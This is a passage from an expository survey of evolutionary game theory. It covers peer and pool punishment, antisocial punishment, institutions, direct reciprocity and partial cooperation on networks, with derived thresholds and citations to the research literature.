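*Defector-accelerated cooperativeness and punishment in public goods games with mutations* (Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2010) reports that at r = 3.5 the intermediate mixture exists only if the cost of punishing is below 0.51. At higher costs, the population switches directly from all defectors to all punishers as the fine rises. Mild cooperators cannot survive at r = 3.5 whatever the fine, because cooperators on this lattice need an r above 3.74 to survive without punishment.

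When fines are so high that defectors die out early, only punishers and mild cooperators are left, and the contest between them is again a matter of chance. Punishers usually win because they are in the majority by then, but some simulations needed up to ten million rounds to finish. Very rare mutations shorten this time considerably.

Helbing and colleagues found that punishers also displaced mild cooperators in groups of 9, 13, 21 and 25. Replacing 99 percent of the lattice's links with random ones, while every player kept four neighbours, gave similar results. But in the game with loners, random links turned a steady mixture into wide swings. Random links probably affect the punishers less because they win outright and do not depend on different regions staying at different stages of a cycle.

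### How high must fines be?

*Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* applies its replicator equation to punishment and derives exact thresholds for weak selection under pairwise comparison, on networks where everyone has k neighbours. Under these assumptions, the network alone does not help cooperators in the public goods game. They need r > k + 1 to beat defectors, as in a well-mixed population. Any advantage punishers have on the network must therefore come from punishment.

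With peer punishment, defectors die out from every starting mixture that includes punishers if the fine exceeds

β* = [(k + 1)/3][c − rc/(k + 1) + kα] − α.

For r = 3, c = 1, α = 0.7 and k = 4, this is (5/3)(0.4 + 2.8) − 0.7, or about 4.63.

We can recover this number by counting encounters. Suppose a few punishers have appeared among defectors, and compare a punisher with a defector next to it. Because of recent copying, one of the punisher's other three neighbours is, on average, also a punisher. Each player has 4 co-players in each of its 5 games, or 20 encounters in total. The punisher has 17 encounters with defectors and 3 with punishers. It loses 17 × 0.7 = 11.9 by punishing and 5 × 0.4 = 2 by contributing. The defector also has 3 encounters with punishers, so it loses 3β in fines. Both gain equally from other players' contributions, so the punisher earns more if 3β > 13.9, or β > 4.63.

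In a well-mixed population, the same punisher would encounter defectors 20 times, and its rivals would almost never encounter punishers. On the network, by contrast, the punisher's rivals are fined even when punishers are rare.

The threshold rises steeply with the number of neighbours, because a punisher in a larger group has more defectors to punish. With eight neighbours and the same r, c and α, it is 18.1.

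Once defectors are gone, the population again drifts between mixtures of punishers and mild cooperators. With a fine of 5, the mixture resists defectors as long as mild cooperators make up less than about 98 percent of it. If their share drifts higher, defectors can spread again, but only for a while, because punishers can now invade a population of defectors. Cooperation is therefore secure on this network even though the share of punishers keeps drifting.

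### Why pool punishment leads to a cycle

Pool punishers pay α into a fund before they know whether anyone will defect. A defector then pays β if at least one of its co-players contributed to the fund. As with peer punishment, there is a fine above which defectors cannot hold the population:

β* = [(k + 1)/2][c − rc/(k + 1) + α],

which comes to 2.5 × (0.4 + 0.7) = 2.75 in the example. Counting works here too. A pool punisher pays 0.7 + 0.4 in each of five games, or 5.5 in total. When punishers are rare, the defector next to it pays a fine in two of its five games, the one centred on itself and the one centred on the punisher. The punisher does better if 2β > 5.5.

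Pool punishment does not necessarily achieve the same result with lower fines. A defector surrounded by peer punishers loses 4β in fines per game, while one surrounded by pool punishers loses β.

The two systems differ more after defectors are beaten. Peer punishers give up payoff only when there is someone to punish, while pool punishers give up 0.7 in every game, so mild cooperators earn more than pool punishers and displace them. Defectors then displace the mild cooperators, and if the fine is above 2.75, pool punishers displace the defectors. This cycle repeats, so cooperation keeps returning, but no cooperative state is stable. Without the network, defectors resist pool punishers at any fine, and the population ends with only defectors.

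Simulations under stronger selection produce the same main outcomes, along with some that the weak-selection equation does not. For example, pool punishers and defectors can coexist, and their mixture can take the place of one strategy in a three-way cycle. With peer punishment and moderate fines, the result can depend on whether a small colony of punishers outlives the mild cooperators, which is more likely in a large population.

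The thresholds can be far apart. When r was 3.8 and the cost of punishing was 0.1, Helbing and colleagues found that defectors vanished at a fine of about 0.33. They divided fines and costs by four, so this is about 0.08 for each meeting between a punisher and a defector. The weak-selection formula with the same values gives 0.54. Part of the gap arises because, under strong selection, clusters already help cooperators at this r without punishment. The exact thresholds are therefore more useful for understanding why a network helps punishers than for predicting how high a fine has to be.

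### When a network makes punishment less effective

Mild fines work less well on a network than in a well-mixed population. This shows in the reverse of the earlier situation, where a few defectors appear among peer punishers. In a well-mixed population, all 20 of a defector's encounters are with punishers, who hardly ever have to punish. The defector saves 2 by defecting and loses 20β in fines, so punishers resist it once β exceeds 0.1. On the network, 3 of the 20 encounters are with other defectors, so the defector loses only 17β. The punisher next to it also has 3 encounters with defectors and loses 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 by punishing them. Punishers therefore resist only if 17β > 2 + 2.1, which requires β above 0.24.

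Clustering thus helps whichever of the two types is rarer. If x is the defectors' share in a population of defectors and peer punishers, the punishers' advantage per game in a well-mixed population is

A(x) = kβ(1 − x) − kαx − (c − rc/(k + 1)).

On the network, punishers gain ground when

(k + 1)A(x) + 3(α + β)(2x − 1) > 0.

The added term is positive when defectors are in the majority and negative when they are in the minority. For fines between the extremes, it changes the share with which punishers must start in order to win:

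| Fine β | Well-mixed population | Network with four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 89% | cannot win |
| 0.7 | 57% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 30% | 21% |
| 5 | 14% | any share |

Punishers need a majority to win when the fine is below 0.9, and the network raises the share they need. It lowers that share when the fine is above 0.9. For pool punishment, the network's effect reverses at a fine of about 1.47. A researcher who tested only weak punishment might therefore conclude that networks harm cooperation.

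### Defectors who punish defectors

A player can punish defectors without contributing anything. This punishing defector loses payoff both when it punishes others and when it is fined. It dies out in a well-mixed population and usually on a lattice too, but it can survive on a lattice if punishing reduces its payoff only slightly.

In the four-strategy simulations of Helbing and colleagues, punishers and punishing defectors formed an alliance when r was 3.5, the fine 0.12 and the cost of punishing 0.005. Defectors first eliminated the mild cooperators. The punishers and punishing defectors then eliminated the ordinary defectors, leaving only the two punishing types after 12,000 rounds. The punishing defectors benefited from the punishers' contributions, and the punishers got help against ordinary defectors. At r = 3.5 this is possible only if the cost of punishing is below 0.013, so the alliance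 is a minor exception.

*Punish, but not too hard* examines a model with defectors who punish but no cooperators who do, and finds that a higher fine can reduce cooperation. At r = 3.8 and a cost of 0.01, mild cooperators and punishing defectors can together expel the ordinary defectors if the fine is moderate. Between fines of about 2.17 and 3.88, all three types coexist, and cooperation falls as the fine rises. Above 3.88, the punishing defectors disappear, and the lattice looks exactly as it would without punishment. Helbing and colleagues explain that punishing defectors also fine each other, so a higher fine makes them rarer, until too few are left to hold back the ordinary defectors.

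When cooperators did the punishing, cooperation never fell as the fine rose. The claim that higher fines promote cooperation is therefore reliable only if the people who impose the fines also contribute.

### Defectors who punish cooperators

Experiments show that people also punish contributors, which researchers call antisocial punishment. It is not just revenge for earlier fines. Rand and Nowak (2011), in *The evolution of anti-social punishment in optional public goods games*, analysed data from public goods experiments in 16 cities. In five, including Minsk, Muscat and Riyadh, people who contributed less than the punisher were not significantly more likely to be punished than people who contributed at least as much.

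The label "antisocial" can be misleading when applied to all punishment of cooperators. *The social benefits of “anti-social” punishment* reports that such punishment can help sustain cooperation if conditional cooperators use it against people who cooperate unconditionally. In the models below, however, antisocial punishers do not contribute.

Rand, Armao and colleagues added this behaviour to structured populations in *Anti-social punishment can prevent the co-evolution of punishment and cooperation* (2010). Earlier spatial models had let players punish only defectors. When players could also punish cooperators, selection sometimes favoured those who did, and costly punishment no longer promoted cooperation. Powers, Taylor and Bryson found the effect described in their title, *Punishment can promote defection in group-structured populations* (2012).

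The counting argument shows why a network offers so little protection here. Suppose that every defector punishes cooperators, with the same cost α and fine β that apply when peer punishers punish defectors. A rare punisher still has 17 encounters with defectors, but it now loses both α and β in each, for a total of 17(α + β), plus 2 for contributing. The antisocial defector next to it has 3 encounters with punishers and loses 3(α + β). The punisher is always worse off, and a higher fine widens the gap, so the threshold of 4.63 no longer exists.

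But antisocial punishers have second-order free-riders of their own. In a population without cooperators they have nobody to punish, so they earn exactly as much as ordinary defectors and may lose ground by chance. When a few cooperators do appear, antisocial punishers pay to punish them and ordinary defectors do not. If a fraction a of the defectors are antisocial, rare peer punishers can spread when

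3β + 3αa > 2 + 17α + 17βa.

With α = 0.7 and β = 5, this requires a to be below about 1.3 percent. At a fine of 10, the limit is 9.6 percent, and it stays below 3/17 (about 18 percent) however large the fine. Under weak selection, prosocial punishers can return only after ordinary defectors have replaced nearly all the antisocial punishers.

In *Second-order free-riding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), Szolnoki and Perc found a more favourable version of this effect on a lattice under stronger selection. Their model has four strategies: ordinary cooperators, ordinary defectors, cooperators who punish defectors, and defectors who punish cooperators (antisocial punishers). Ordinary defectors can form a layer around clusters of punishing cooperators and keep antisocial punishers away. The antisocial punishers therefore need not be rare across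 the lattice, as long as they are absent from the borders where punishing cooperators advance.

The negative 2010 result and the positive 2017 result are therefore compatible. With antisocial punishment, high fines may no longer be guaranteed to eliminate defectors on a network, but free-riding among the defectors sometimes restores that guarantee.

### Loners who punish

Punishment can also become established in a well-mixed population if players may abstain. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* describes this as one possible origin of peer punishment, since defectors prevail when the game is compulsory. With abstention, the population cycles among cooperators, defectors and loners, who abstain. Cooperators keep coming back, and some of them will be punishers. Defectors cannot easily displace punishers, so the cycle stops at a cooperative state.

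Rand and Nowak tested whether this depends on who may punish. In their model, groups of five form at random from a population of 100. Each player cooperates, defects or abstains as a "loner", and may then punish any member of its group. A strategy specifies one of these three actions and whether to punish each of cooperators, defectors and loners, which makes 3 × 8 = 24 strategies. Mutation is rare. The table gives the average share of each action over 100,000 random choices of the loner's income, the cost of punishing, the fine and r.

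| Punishment allowed | Cooperators | Defectors | Loners |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34% | 18% | 48% |
| cooperators may punish defectors | 87% | 6% | 8% |
| everyone may punish anyone | 34% | 30% | 37% |

With the full set, cooperation falls back to its level without punishment. In more than 98 percent of the parameter choices, fewer than half of the players cooperated. Half of the strategies in the restricted set cooperate, compared with a third in the other two sets, so mutation explains a little of the difference, but it cannot explain a rise to 87 percent.

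Punishment protects whoever uses it from those they punish. This holds for cooperators who punish defectors, defectors who punish loners, and loners who punish cooperators. Each of these three strategies had a share of between 20 and 22 percent. In the restricted model, only cooperators had this protection.

Effective punishment hinders cooperation in this model. Rand and Nowak found that in a sample of parameter choices, cooperation exceeded 65 percent mainly where r was high and fines were almost negligible. The average fine in those cases was 0.11, compared with 7.45 overall. Strong fines let all three types defend themselves equally well, so each holds about a third of the population.

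A questionable feature of the model is that loners do most of the antisocial punishing. Based on the average shares of the 24 strategies, about four fifths of the players who punish cooperators are loners. They decline to join the game, yet give up some of their own payoff to harm those who contributed. Rand and Nowak's online experiments lend this some support. Participants who chose a fixed payment over an optional game spent more on punishing the highest contributors in a later game that they had to join. Because that game was compulsory, the result does not show that people who stay out of a game punish those inside it.

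García and Traulsen raised this objection in *Leaving the loners alone* (2012), arguing that prosocial punishment can prevail again if loners take no part in punishment. Defectors can then no longer defend themselves against loners, nor loners against cooperators, but cooperators can still punish the defectors who would otherwise displace them in the cycle.

### Institutions that players can see

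García and Traulsen (2019) moved from individual punishment to institutions in *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*. Before the public goods game, each player may pay to support an institution that fines defectors, one that fines cooperators, both, or neither. Loners neither punish nor receive fines. The well-mixed population has 50 players, who play in groups of five with r = 3 and pay 0.7 for each institution they support.

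García and Traulsen began with players who cannot see which institutions exist. These players have nine possible strategies: the loner, plus eight that combine one of four ways of supporting institutions with one of two actions. Adding the antisocial options lowered cooperation by about six percentage points. They call this a collapse of the public good, which seems too strong. In Rand and Nowak's model, where loners could punish, cooperation fell by more than 50 points.

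The outcome changes if players can see the institutions before they decide whether to contribute. A strategy then needs an action for each of four situations: no institution, only the prosocial one, only the antisocial one, or both. This gives 4 × 16 = 64 strategies, or 65 with the loner. In simulations with the full set, the population spent most of its time in a mixture of supporters and opportunists. Supporters pay for the prosocial institution and cooperate when it exists. Opportunists pay for no institution, cooperate when the prosocial one exists, and defect when there is none.

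The mixture is stable because each type does better when it is rare. One supporter is enough to establish the institution, after which everyone in the group contributes and earns r − 1 = 2. A supporter pays the fee and keeps 1.3. An opportunist keeps the full 2, but only if at least one of its four co-players is a supporter. If opportunists have a share x, this happens with probability 1 − x<sup>4</sup>. The two types earn the same when

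2(1 − x<sup>4</sup>) = 1.3,

which gives x ≈ 0.77. About 23 percent of the players support the institution, and it exists in 73 percent of groups. If an institution needs two supporters, their share rises to 43 percent, and the institution exists in 72 percent of groups.

No other single strategy can enter this mixture. Players who cooperate without an institution lose to the opportunists, who exploit them. Players who defect despite the institution pay fines. Players who support the antisocial institution pay the same fee as prosocial supporters, and when they defect, they also pay a fine larger than the contribution they save.

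In this model, mild cooperation is no longer a threat. Opportunists are second-order free-riders, but they defect as soon as the institution disappears, which makes supporting the institution worthwhile again. The option to abstain is also unnecessary, because a population of defectors can drift towards opportunists, who behave like defectors until the first supporter appears.

García and Traulsen did not test any of this on a network, and their result for well-mixed populations may change on one. Supporters and opportunists each do better when rare, as cooperators and defectors do in the snowdrift game, and Hauert and Doebeli found that a lattice can lower cooperation in that kind of game.

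## What changes when players can react to past behaviour?

Players who meet the same neighbour many times can respond to what that neighbour did before. On a network, this lets cooperation succeed at much smaller benefits than the rule b/c > k requires. However, reciprocators can drift into unconditional cooperation, which then allows defectors to spread. Two-strategy models cannot show this weakness. In the simplest case, defectors can spread this way only when b/c is below k, so the threshold in the old rule still matters.

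### Strategies with a memory

In most models of repeated games, another round follows with a fixed probability. A memory-one strategy bases each move on what both players did in the previous round. It specifies four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round.

| Strategy | Both cooperated | Only the partner defected | Only the player defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
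| always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| tit-for-tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| generous tit-for-tat | 1 | q | 1 | q |
| win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| an extortioner, for b = 3c | 5/7 | 0 | 5/7 | 0 |

Tit-for-tat works badly when players make mistakes. One accidental defection starts a series of retaliations, and in an endless game with occasional mistakes, two tit-for-tat players cooperate only half the time. Generous players end the retaliation by forgiving a defection with probability q. Under win-stay, lose-shift, a player repeats its last move if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. If one of two such players defects by mistake, both defect in the next round and then return to cooperation.

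Defectors can exploit win-stay, lose-shift because it cooperates with them in every other round, which gives them b/2 per round. In a well-mixed population, it therefore resists defectors only if b − c > b/2, or b/c > 2. On a large network with four neighbours per player and death-birth updating, this threshold falls to about 1.63, based on the earlier condition for resisting rare invaders, 15R + S > 11T + 5P. *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity* (Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues, 2013) simulated spatial populations with memory-one strategies and found that cooperation prevailed even in strong dilemmas.

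### Tit-for-tat against defectors alone

With only two strategies, repetition and networks work well together. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, calculated when tit-for-tat displaces defectors from any starting share. These are the critical values of b/c under weak selection and death-birth updating:

| Average number of rounds | 3 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 100 neighbours | Well-mixed |
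|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 2.74 | 9.02 | 90 | never |
| 2 | 1.86 | 5.29 | 50.25 | never |
| 10 | 1.15 | 1.83 | 10.81 | never |

The first row nearly matches the rule b/c > k, because players who meet barely more than once have little past behaviour to react to. With ten rounds, a network where each player has ten neighbours needs a b/c ratio of only 1.83.

Repetition also helps under birth-death updating, where unconditional cooperators never succeed. With three neighbours and two rounds on average, tit-for-tat displaces defectors whatever its initial share once b/c exceeds 4. The network raises from 2 to 2.5 the ratio that established tit-for-tat players need to resist defectors, but lowers from 4 to 3.25 the ratio that a single tit-for-tat player needs for a better than neutral chance of taking over.

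Keeping track of many partners is hard, so Ohtsuki and Nowak also let the error rate grow with the number of neighbours. If players with ten neighbours choose the wrong move a quarter of the time, a single tit-for-tat player needs b/c above 2.79 to have a better than neutral chance of taking over, even in an endless game with death-birth updating. With 100 neighbours and the higher error rate that follows, the threshold is 23.5.

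### How drift lets defectors in

These calculations leave out unconditional cooperators, who can accumulate by chance among tit-for-tat players. Once they are common enough, defectors can exploit them and spread, much as defectors spread among punishers when mild cooperators become common. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No strategy can win in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, call this an indirect invasion, in which a neutral mutant allows a strategy to invade that could not have done so by itself. No single contest between two strategies reveals it, because in a long game defectors fail against a population of only tit-for-tat players, and tit-for-tat ties with unconditional cooperation. The pairwise results taken together might suggest the route, but the amount of drift needed depends on the mixture of strategies.

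Let y be the share of unconditional cooperators among the residents. In a long game, a rare defector earns yb per round in a well-mixed population, while the residents earn b − c. Defectors therefore spread once y exceeds 1 − c/b.

On the network with four neighbours and death-birth updating, we can use the condition for rare invaders again. The residents earn R = b − c from each other and S = −yc from a defector, and a defector earns T = yb from them and P = 0 from other defectors. Defectors can then spread if

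y > 15(b − c)/(11b + c).

| b/c | Share needed, well-mixed | Share needed, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 43% |
| 2 | 50% | 65% |
| 3 | 67% | 88% |
| 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 6 | 83% | defectors cannot spread |

The network lets a population drift further before defectors can exploit it, but does not stop the drift. Above b/c = 4, even a population of only unconditional cooperators resists defectors. This is the two-strategy rule b/c > k, which here is the condition under which drift can no longer let defectors in. The same percentages also give the largest forgiveness probability q at which generous tit-for-tat resists defectors. Unconditional cooperation is the case q = 1.

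Indirect invasions can also involve other strategies and other neutral mutants. When players make mistakes, win-stay, lose-shift is partly protected from drift, because a player using it who accidentally defects against an unconditional cooperator gains and keeps defecting. But García and van Veelen explain that if any strategy may appear and the game is long enough, no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is safe from every indirect invasion. In their simulations, indirect invasions made up over 80 percent of the transitions between prevailing strategies in populations above 500, and up to 100 percent in populations of 1,000.

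How often cooperation collapses depends strongly on the mutation rate. In *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity*, Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak (2023) simulated 100 players in a well-mixed population with b/c of about 1.43. Players could always defect, always cooperate or play a generous tit-for-tat with q = 0.1. When fewer than about 0.4 percent of updates were mutations, nearly everyone defected nearly all the time. At mutation rates between about 2.5 and 6 percent, players cooperated about 90 percent of the time.

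Mutation keeps introducing a few defectors, and generous tit-for-tat does better against them than unconditional cooperation does. The two strategies are therefore no longer neutral, and selection opposes the drift towards unconditional cooperation. Mutation also supplies enough reciprocators to break up a population of defectors. With a full range of strategies, Tkadlec and colleagues had seen cooperation rise and then fall as the mutation rate increased. The model no longer reproduced this pattern when they removed unconditional cooperation from the list.

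Large populations strengthen this effect. Nowak's *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) found that 1,000 players under strong selection spent nearly all their time cooperating when the mutation rate was between 0.5 and 5 percent. Below 0.01 percent, they spent more time defecting than cooperating. Defectors arriving from elsewhere can have a similar effect. *Evolutionary games on minimally structured populations* (2007) modelled a mix of local and global contact, and found that local cycles of cooperation, defection and reciprocity become stable only if enough defectors arrive. Calculations that assume rare mutation may therefore exaggerate how often drift destroys cooperation.

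### Three strategies on lattices

In *Spatial evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game with three strategies and external constraints* (2000), Szabó, Antal and colleagues simulated unconditional cooperators, defectors and tit-for-tat players on lattices of one, two and three dimensions. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1, defecting against an unconditional cooperator earned between 1 and 2, and all other payoffs were 0. Each player compared itself with one random neighbour and copied it only if the neighbour had earned more, so drift was impossible.

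Without tit-for-tat, every simulation ended with only defectors, who broke through wherever a front of cooperators became uneven. With tit-for-tat in the starting mixture, large lattices always ended without defectors. On the square lattice, a four-by-four block of tit-for-tat players was enough for this. Defectors could not break into the block's centre, and it expanded after they had eliminated the unconditional cooperators nearby.

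This apparently complete success for reciprocity occurred under a copying rule that prevents indirect invasion. Players never copy a neighbour who earns the same, so tit-for-tat players do not drift into unconditional cooperation. Szabó and colleagues then added a process much like drift, in which a player chosen to update was forced, with probability p, to become an unconditional cooperator.

In a population of only cooperators and defectors, such pressure always increased cooperation. When tit-for-tat players were also present, a little pressure reduced cooperation in two and three dimensions. Forced cooperators appeared in areas held by tit-for-tat players, defectors invaded those areas, and tit-for-tat players then displaced the defectors. On the square lattice with a temptation below 1.5, tit-for-tat died out when p reached 0.112, and defectors disappeared only when p reached 0.297.

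The lattice still makes a large difference. In the well-mixed version of the model, any positive p eventually eliminates tit-for-tat, and at p = 0.1 defectors end up as 89 percent of the population. On the square lattice, all three strategies survive at p = 0.1.

*Phase diagrams for three-strategy evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games on regular graphs* (Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó, 2009) deducts a monitoring cost from tit-for-tat players' payoffs in every game, because they have to watch their partners. Unconditional cooperators then earn more than tit-for-tat players and displace them by selection, whereas without the cost they did so by drift. Defectors displace the cooperators, and clusters of tit-for-tat players displace the defectors. This last step requires a network, because a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors bears the cost and gains nothing.

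On the square lattice there were three possible outcomes:

- If monitoring was cheap enough, all three strategies coexisted with steady overall shares. At a temptation of 1.99, this required a cost below 0.468.
- If the temptation was barely above 1 and monitoring was not very cheap, tit-for-tat died out, and cooperators and defectors coexisted as they do without it.
- Otherwise, only defectors survived.

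In the second case, the third strategy does not change the final result. Elsewhere, it lets cooperators survive at temptation levels that would eliminate them in a two-strategy game. Raising the temptation also allowed the mixture to survive at higher monitoring costs, because strengthening defectors again mainly helped the strategy that displaces them.

On a random network with four neighbours, the shares could also swing widely, as they do in the game with loners. Small changes in the monitoring cost switched the swings on and off. This is what happened with 25 million players and a temptation of 1.6:

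| Monitoring cost | Behaviour on the random network |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | the shares oscillate |
| 0.08 | steady mixture |
| 0.125 to 0.17 | the shares oscillate, more widely as the cost rises |
| 0.25 | steady mixture |
| higher still | only defectors |

For some other values, a tiny increase in temptation turned a steady mixture into swings in which each strategy in turn took over almost the whole population. These simulations used a mutation rate of one player in 100,000 per round of updating. Without mutation, a strategy could die out by chance even in the largest populations, so the lasting swings depend on these rare mutations.

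### Repetition and structure with very many strategies

Three strategies are still very few. Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, allowed every strategy that a finite automaton can carry out. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of internal states, each of which sets the next move. Mutants can therefore play any of infinitely many strategies, including ones that react to long histories.

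In a well-mixed population, repetition alone produced endless swings between cooperation and defection, because indirect invasions removed each equilibrium in turn. Defection was considerably more common. Repetition combined with a small amount of assortment, where players are more likely to meet their own type, led to high levels of cooperation based on conditional strategies.

According to a Max Planck Society release, *Scientists develop new theoretical model on the evolution of cooperation* (2012), strong assortment produced cooperation even when repetition was rare. But when assortment was strong, a lot of repetition could reduce cooperation, because reciprocity can protect defectors from invasion just as it protects cooperators. The combination that reliably produced high cooperation was a lot of repetition with a little structure.

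Networks create assortment, but they also make neighbours compete with each other. The result therefore makes it plausible that sparse networks stabilise reciprocity against a very wide range of mutants, but does not establish this for a given network and update rule.

### Extortioners as a stepping stone

Some memory-one strategies guarantee a player a fixed multiple of the partner's payoff. William Press and Freeman Dyson described these extortionate strategies in 2012. The one in the table works for b = 3 and c = 1. An extortioner using it never cooperates after the partner defects, and cooperates with probability 5/7 after the partner cooperates. Against it, an unconditional cooperator earns 3 × 5/7 − 1 = 8/7 per round, while the extortioner earns 3 − 5/7 = 16/7, twice as much.

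Extortion does poorly once it is common. Two extortioners cannot each earn twice what the other earns, so in a long game they end up defecting and earn nothing. García and van Veelen note that extortionate strategies can help cooperation emerge but are never a stable outcome of evolution.

Extortioners give unconditional cooperators an indirect way to invade a population of defectors. Extortioners and defectors earn nothing against each other or their own kind, so extortioners can accumulate among defectors by chance. Cooperators lose 1 to each defector but gain 8/7 from each extortioner. In a well-mixed population, they can therefore invade once extortioners make up about 47 percent. Under the replicator equation for a network with four neighbours per player and death-birth updating, 16 percent is enough, because cooperators also meet one another.

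Without defectors, a well-mixed population settles at 80 percent cooperators and 20 percent extortioners, while on the network cooperators displace the extortioners completely. But b/c is 3, and each player has four neighbours. Because b/c is less than the number of neighbours, defectors can invade the cooperators and restart the cycle. If b/c were above 4, the cycle would stop at cooperation.

### Linking games with the same partner

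People often deal with the same person in several settings, such as at work and in a club. Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, modelled this with two networks of the same players. Each network has its own repeated donation game, with its own benefit and cost.

Two players who are neighbours on both networks can link the games, so that a defection in one leads to retaliation in both. Their strategy has ten probabilities of cooperating, five for each game: one for the opening move and four for the partner's possible pairs of previous moves. Players who are neighbours on only one network react only to what happens there, which takes three probabilities. Overlap is the number of links that the two networks share, divided by the number in at least one of them.

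When the networks were identical, linking the games produced more cooperation in both than in a well-mixed population. Linking became less effective as the networks overlapped less or as players misremembered past moves more often. With little overlap, most partners in one game cannot retaliate in the other, so a player has less to lose by defecting in the game where cooperating requires a large sacrifice.

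Unintended links between games, by contrast, make cooperation harder to maintain, especially in densely connected groups. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (2018) considers players whose experience with one partner influences how they treat another. These players need to be more forgiving than they would without crosstalk, and tit-for-tat is not forgiving enough.

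### Does b/c > k still mark a boundary?

For weak selection and rare mutation, there is a general answer. Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions*, asked when players cooperate in more than half of their moves in the long run. Let τ be the critical b/c for a game played once on a given network, which is k on a large network where everyone has k neighbours. With repetition and death-birth updating, the threshold becomes

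b/c > (Lτ + 1)/(τ + L),

provided that τ and L are both above 1. The number L depends on the available strategies, the length of the game and the error rate, but not on the network. In an endless game without mistakes, L is 5 if players react only to the partner's last move and about 2.2 if they react to both players' last moves. Both figures are for strategies that never choose at random.

| Threshold for a game played once | Reacting to the partner's last move | Reacting to both last moves |
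|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.33 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 3.40 | 1.89 |
| very large | 5 | 2.21 |

The threshold still rises with the number of neighbours, but no longer without limit. The earlier calculation with tit-for-tat and two unconditional strategies fits the same pattern with L = 3, since selection opposes defectors above (3k + 1)/(k + 3). Sun and colleagues confirmed the thresholds in simulations with 50 players on random and scale-free networks. They also found that longer memory lowers L in endless games but is of little use in short ones.

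Mistakes can restore the threshold τ from the game without repetition. If players react only to the partner's last move and never choose at random, they have four possible strategies: unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit-for-tat and its opposite. In an endless game between such players, any positive error rate makes L infinite, which returns the threshold to τ. With mistakes, a population of either conditional strategy cooperates half of the time, so overall cooperation exceeds one half only if unconditional cooperators outnumber unconditional defectors. In this game, that happens under the same condition as without repetition.

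This exact return occurs only with such simple strategies. When players react to both players' last moves, L stays positive at low error rates and repetition still helps. At higher error rates, L becomes negative and repetition makes cooperation harder than in a game played once.

A boundary that rises with the number of neighbours can also appear when players don't copy each other. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2019) models players who choose between defection and a form of reciprocity by predicting their own future payoffs. Reciprocators stop playing with a neighbour who has defected, then try again after a few rounds.

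Suppose that a player has k neighbours, of whom k<sub>C</sub> cooperate, and that c = 1. Let P be the long-run probability that a reciprocator is currently giving a defecting neighbour another chance. A reciprocator earns b − 1 from each cooperating neighbour and loses P on average to each defecting one. A defector earns bP from each cooperating neighbour and nothing from the others. Reciprocity is the better choice if k<sub>C</sub>(b − 1) − (k − k<sub>C</sub>)P > k<sub>C</sub>bP, which simplifies to

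b > 1 + (k/k<sub>C</sub>) × P/(1 − P).

In the main simulations, players reconsidered their strategy in 5 percent of rounds, which gives P ≈ 0.20. A player with one cooperating neighbour then needs b/c above about 2.03 if it has four neighbours and 3.06 if it has eight. These figures assume that players look infinitely far ahead. Shorter horizons raise the threshold, and players who consider only the next round always defect. When Dercole and colleagues doubled the average number of neighbours from four to eight in simulations with 1,000 players, the threshold also rose on both lattices and irregular networks.

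Reciprocity is essential to cooperation in this model. As reciprocators return to defecting neighbours sooner, P approaches 1 and the threshold grows without limit. If they never return, P is 0 and any b above c is enough. But the model contains only reciprocators and defectors, so it doesn't show whether cooperation would last if some reciprocators became unconditional cooperators.

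## What changes when cooperation comes in degrees?

Reciprocators treat partners differently, but in each move they usually still either cooperate fully or not at all. People also give a little, help some of the time, or help only certain neighbours. In the donation game, the rule b/c > k still holds with these degrees of cooperation. In other games, they can change how much cooperation a network supports, and a partial cooperator can replace cooperators that would otherwise survive on the network.

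### Three ways to cooperate halfway

Suppose that a player has four neighbours and plays the donation game with each. It can cooperate halfway in three ways:

- with a mixed strategy, it cooperates with probability one half in every game
- with a graded investment, it gives each neighbour b/2 at a cost of c/2
- with neighbour-specific actions, it helps two neighbours and refuses the other two.

On average, the player pays 2c and provides 2b in all three cases.

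For mixed strategies and graded investments, Ohtsuki and Nowak's condition for resisting rare invaders leads to a simple test. Under weak selection and death-birth updating, a slightly higher level of cooperation spreads if

k × (its effect on the player's own payoff) + (its effect on the partner's payoff) > 0.

In the donation game, the two effects are proportional to −c and b, so the test becomes b/c > k. This test doesn't depend on the current level of cooperation, so the population moves all the way to full cooperation or to none. The theorem on structure coefficients gives the same threshold. With five evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 and rare mutation, selection favours the two highest levels if b/c > k and the two lowest if b/c < k.

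This agreement depends on the fact that, in the donation game, a player's help is worth the same whatever the partner does. In the snowdrift game, by contrast, shovelling is worth less when the other driver also shovels.

### Mixed strategies in the snowdrift game

The earlier snowdrift game has b = 1.5 and c = 1, so R = 1, S = 0.5, T = 1.5 and P = 0. If everyone cooperates with probability p, a small increase in one player's probability changes that player's payoff in proportion to 0.5 − p and its partner's in proportion to 1.5 − p. In a well-mixed population, only the effect on the player's own payoff matters, and p settles at 0.5. On a network with four neighbours, p settles where 4(0.5 − p) + (1.5 − p) = 0, which gives 0.7.

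| Available strategies | Cooperation, well-mixed | Cooperation, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| always cooperate and always defect | 50% | 90% |
| any probability of cooperating | 50% | 70% |

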